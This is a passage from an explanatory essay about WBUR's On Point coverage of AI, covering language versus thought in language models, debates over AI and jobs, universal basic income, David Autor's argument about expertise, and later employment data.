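Chakrabarti asked whether the resemblance between brains and networks was superficial. Kanwisher thought it wasn't, though she added that they are not the same thing. Chakrabarti admitted she didn't like hearing this and wanted to "hold onto the romance of the black box". Kanwisher was thrilled because she finally had hypotheses she could test. But these networks sort pictures and are not chatbots, and a machine that sees somewhat as people do doesn't necessarily think as they do.

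Kanwisher's remarks about language bear more directly on chatbots. She said the brain has regions that respond only to language, as her MIT colleague Ev Fedorenko has shown. If language has its own brain regions, a system might master language without mastering the rest of thought. Kanwisher and Fedorenko had helped develop this argument with Anna Ivanova, the psychologist who later appeared in the third *Brainwaves* episode. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes formal linguistic competence, which is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, which is understanding and using language in the world. A chatbot with only formal competence could write clear, grammatical instructions for fixing a tap, but following them could flood the kitchen.

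The paper dates from January 2023, the month of the ChatGPT hour, and helps explain what Smith disliked. People who speak fluently usually have some understanding, so a fluent machine seems to understand more than it does. Proving the Riemann hypothesis, however, took far more than fluency. The distinction between fluency and understanding is still useful, but it doesn't limit how much understanding a machine can acquire.

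The third episode of WBUR's *Brainwaves*, "Is AI actually thinking?", aired on 11 February. It covered scientists' use of AI to explain human thinking, and WBUR said it was about what AI teaches us about our own capacity for thought.

### Making AI work for people

The title of the March 2026 hour, "How to make AI work for us", echoes a complaint from the previous summer, when WBUR summarized Mollick's view that public conversation neglects "making the technology work for people". The title also implies that AI is here to stay. Sivertson had made the same point in the therapy hour, when she compared chatbot therapy to toothpaste that nobody can put back in the tube and then asked how to make it work better for patients.

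This advice is useful to people who have already tried ChatGPT, a large share of the audience by 2026. But it doesn't address Smith's question of whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, because someone deciding how to use a chatbot sees almost none of the electricity, water or land it requires. Residents near a proposed data center see more of this, and in May 2026 the program covered a small Utah county that was fighting one.

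## Did its guests expect AI to destroy jobs or improve them?

On Point spent two radio hours on the worry that employers might use AI such as ChatGPT to do people's jobs. The first, WBUR's *Is the rise of AI the best argument for universal basic income?* (2023), aired on 12 September 2023 and again on Labor Day 2024. The second, WBUR's *How artificial intelligence can help American workers* (2024), aired on 20 May 2024 and again on 30 December.

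Chakrabarti began both hours with an estimate of 300 million jobs from economists at Goldman Sachs, but her description of it changed. In 2023 she said AI could "fully replace" that many jobs across the big economies, then later in the hour said they could be lost or degraded. In 2024 she said AI could automate them worldwide by 2030. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, said most such forecasts count jobs that AI will affect or change, not jobs it will replace.

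### The case for a basic income

The 2023 hour's question came partly from Chakrabarti's love of *The Expanse*, a series of science-fiction novels by Daniel Abraham and Ty Franck. In the books, machines do most of the work on an Earth of 30 billion people. The government supports those without jobs through "Basic", which provides housing, food, minimal health care and clothes that may be made of paper. In the television version, one man joined the waiting list for vocational training at 17 and is still on it at 52.

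Franck pointed out that Basic is not a universal basic income, because it gives people services instead of money. He thought this would make it easier to sell to voters, who wouldn't have to worry about recipients spending money on drugs. He had been under constant pressure to replace people when he worked as an operations manager, so he also expected companies to do so as soon as they could. His experience is good evidence that companies want to replace workers, but it doesn't show that AI will let them.

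Scott Santens, who runs a foundation that campaigns for a basic income, said nobody knew how many jobs AI would take, and that the insecurity was already harming people. By his figures, workers' health falls by 2.4 percentage points for every ten-point rise in worry about losing a job.

His main argument was that everyone should receive a share of the extra productivity from AI because everyone helped to train it. Most of his case did not depend on AI destroying jobs. He cited an analysis in which about $50 trillion had gone to the top instead of the bottom 90 percent since the 1970s. He wanted a permanent income that rises with productivity, alongside job training, so that people could refuse bad jobs or start businesses. He said recipients in a Stockton pilot were twice as likely to find full-time work.

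Brynjolfsson agreed that no economic law guarantees everyone a share of the gains, but he did not expect mass unemployment. He said the share of Americans who farm had fallen from about 90 percent to 2 percent over a couple of hundred years, and new jobs had replaced the old ones. Chakrabarti objected that he was now describing a change within ten years. He accepted this and said it would be much more disruptive. He had moved to Silicon Valley, where the people building AI confidently expected each model to improve on the last. If they were right, he said, machines would soon do much of what college graduates do, and most chief executives had no plan for it.

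He did not reject a basic income, but his instinct was to keep people in work. He saw plenty of jobs that only humans can do, for example in health care and child care. He also wanted to change the tax system, which he said taxes labor at about double the marginal rate of capital and so rewards employers for replacing people with machines.

### LaShell Thompson's $500 a month

LaShell Thompson, a mother of four in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had answered calls at a social service agency in an earlier job and connected people with help. She thought an online questionnaire could "cut me out the picture". She earned about $65,000 a year and received $500 a month from the city. She spent half of the city's money on food and saved the rest.

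She now worked on a domestic violence hotline, where callers sometimes waited 20 minutes. AI might shorten the wait, she said, but some callers only want another person to listen. If AI did take her job, a basic income would give her something to fall back on.

Brynjolfsson answered with his own study of a call center, where AI gave human operators hints during calls. They became up to 35 percent more productive, and the least experienced gained most. Customers were happier and operators were less likely to quit.

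Thompson's payments were not a universal basic income either. Cambridge used Covid relief money to pay only families with children and an income below 250 percent of the federal poverty line, for 18 months. Santens disliked income limits because they stigmatize the people who qualify and exclude others who need help. Without such limits, paying $500 a month to roughly 265 million American adults would cost about $1.6 trillion a year. Nobody in the hour estimated the cost.

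Abraham raised a different doubt, asking how people would find meaningful work if money no longer measured it. He and Franck had written a short story about a city where a basic income frees people from want, "but not, it seemed, from wanting". Santens replied that an income lets people choose what matters to them, including unpaid care, which is a good answer for people who already know what they would rather do.

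### David Autor's argument about expertise

David Autor, a labor economist at MIT, thought people should worry about whether jobs would need expertise, rather than whether there would be enough of them. He expected a shortage of workers because the American working-age population was barely growing while the number of retirees rose. Air traffic controllers and crossing guards both prevent collisions, he said, but controllers earn more than four times as much. Almost any adult can become a crossing guard, while a controller needs years of training.

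His argument starts with ordinary computers, which follow rules. From the early 1980s they took over office and factory tasks that people could write down as a series of steps, such as typesetting and much of accounting. Many of the people who did this work had earned middling wages. Doctors, architects and managers did well, because they are paid to make decisions and computers gave them better information. Many of the displaced clerks and production workers could not move into those professions and went into cleaning, security and food service, which pay badly because so many people can do the work.

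AI learns from examples, so it can help with tasks whose rules nobody can write out, such as reading an X-ray or drafting a press release. Autor therefore thought it could help people with less training earn more by making some of the decisions that highly trained professionals have mostly kept for themselves.

Autor used nurse practitioners as his example, while making clear that AI had not created the job. They are registered nurses with an additional master's degree who diagnose illness, prescribe drugs and treat patients, which only doctors used to do. Nurses won that role by campaigning for it against the American Medical Association. Software now supports them with electronic records, help with diagnosis and warnings about harmful drug interactions. With AI, Autor said, they could do a wider range of work, which would make care cheaper and give doctors more competition. He welcomed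 that competition after five very good decades for professionals.

Autor said this would require workers to have enough training to judge the AI's output. Governments would also have to act, he said, because companies have no particular reason to care about total employment. He called his account a good scenario and said it was not guaranteed.

An experiment he described suggests that training may not be enough. His colleagues Nikhil Agarwal and Tobias Salz, with others, gave radiologists an AI tool that alone was about as accurate as 60 percent of radiologists. The radiologists did worse with the tool than without it. When neither they nor the tool was confident, they tended to defer to it, although they had more information about the patient. When both were confident but disagreed, they tended to overrule it. These specialists had years of training and still misjudged when to trust the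 tool, and a nurse practitioner would face the same problem with less training. The results from Brynjolfsson's call center are more encouraging, but a bad hint there does much less harm than a missed case of pneumonia.

### Chakrabarti's objections and the workers she featured

Elise Azara, a marketing director in Spokane, Washington, used AI to draft press releases and blog articles. It saved her time, but when her boss tried it on utility bills, it took figures from the wrong columns. Autor noted that her expertise still mattered because she had to supervise the AI. But Azara had wondered, "am I writing myself out of a job?" Chakrabarti asked what would stop her boss from deciding the AI was good enough without her.

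Autor conceded that this would happen to some people. He gave the example of London's taxi drivers, who spend almost three years memorizing the city's streets. That knowledge lost its economic value when smartphone navigation made it available to everybody.

The 2023 hour started from the possibility that AI will replace people's expertise and leave them needing another source of income, whereas Autor hoped it would spread expertise to people who have too little. The taxi drivers show that one technology can do both, since phones gave everyone the expertise that had set the drivers apart. Nurse practitioners are well paid because the job still requires a master's degree. Autor's scenario therefore depends on AI making expert work easier to enter, but not so easy that anyone can do it. Brynjolfsson's view was closer to Autor's than to the premise of the hour he appeared in.

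Chakrabarti also doubted that politicians would do their part. She said they had failed to protect the middle class for half a century, and that AI was moving much faster than earlier technologies. Autor did not disagree, and said the Industrial Revolution had taken about 60 years to benefit ordinary workers. She told him he had "half sold" her.

She then played a recording of Mike Cooper, a British voice actor who had found a company's website offering a synthetic version of his own voice. She followed it with real and cloned recordings of one of her producers, which she could tell apart but Autor could not. He called the unpaid copying of people's work theft. He thought a legal system of rights and payments could fix it, as licensed streaming had for music after Napster. Such payments would help Cooper, but probably not the illustrator Bruce Kaplan might have hired for a poster, a job on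 which he saved about $1,000.

Autor argued that AI would probably affect workers differently from earlier computers because it was so unlike them, a technology that "can't do math and can't keep facts straight". The remark about math no longer holds, since the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026. As AI makes fewer mistakes, employers need fewer people to catch them. In 2025, Ethan Mollick asked WBUR's listeners which tasks people should keep for themselves.

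The program also covered hiring in WBUR's *How AI is changing the job marketplace*, an hour about who gets a job rather than how many jobs there are. Applicants were using AI to improve their resumes and cover letters, and employers were using it, not always well, to screen out applications.

### What has happened to jobs since?

Irwin and Brown (2026) reported for Axios, in *1m+ missing jobs*, that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic growth would predict. Researchers at the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US compared the actual total of about 31.9 million with the 33.4 million expected if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall came mostly from companies hiring fewer people rather than laying workers off.

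AI is only a possible cause. The researchers said higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed. The timing also calls for caution, because GPT-4 was a month old in April 2023 and few companies could have reorganized their work around it.

The figure can't settle the disagreement between the guests in the two hours. A gap of 4 or 5 percent in one part of the labor market is far from the mass joblessness of *The Expanse*, but it might be an early stage of something larger. The figure also doesn't show whether people outside those jobs have begun to do expert work, as Autor hoped.

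Brynjolfsson later found more direct evidence that AI plays a part. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records through September 2025 from ADP, the country's largest payroll software provider. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16 percent relative to less exposed work, while employment for experienced workers held steady. The researchers controlled for shocks to individual firms, so companies that cut all kinds of staff when interest rates rose should not explain the result. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI automates work instead of helping people do it, the distinction Brynjolfsson had made on air two years earlier.

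New graduates have had similar trouble. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that among the graduates most exposed to AI, employment initially fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent. Earnings fell partly because some graduates moved into lower-paying sectors, much as Autor's clerks had moved into cleaning and security.

These findings are awkward for Autor even though experienced workers have kept their jobs, because his scenario depends on more people having judgment, which they usually learn in junior positions. He had said he would count it a success if more Americans without four-year degrees did high-value work. Heck, Muro and colleagues (2026), in *How AI may reshape career pathways to better jobs*, found that over 15 million such workers are in jobs highly exposed to AI. Nearly 11 million of them are in occupations that have traditionally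 led to better-paid ones, and the researchers expect AI to erode those routes. The Burning Glass researchers, however, think AI is also opening new routes between jobs for people who can reach them.

Other evidence is less alarming. The economist Jed Kolko said in EconoFact's *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2026) that across the broad labor market, workers affected by AI were mostly not faring meaningfully differently from everyone else. Small studies do find big effects on productivity, he said, but economists struggle even to measure which jobs are exposed to AI. According to Irwin's *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (2026), openings rose in October 2026 by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services. Layoffs stayed near historic lows, but the overall hiring rate did not change, so the added openings may not have helped graduates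 find work.

So far Brynjolfsson's forecast of disruption without mass unemployment fits best, but it covered a decade and only three years have passed. The argument over what to do continues. In April 2026 Autor and his MIT colleague Daron Acemoglu discussed wage insurance on The Weekly Show (2026), Jon Stewart's podcast. Such insurance typically covers part of the lost pay when someone who has lost a job takes a worse-paid one, so it costs far less than paying everybody. Irwin and Brown reported that Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, wants to put full employment ahead of cash payments. He would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. Some of those workers could shorten the 20-minute wait on Thompson's hotline.
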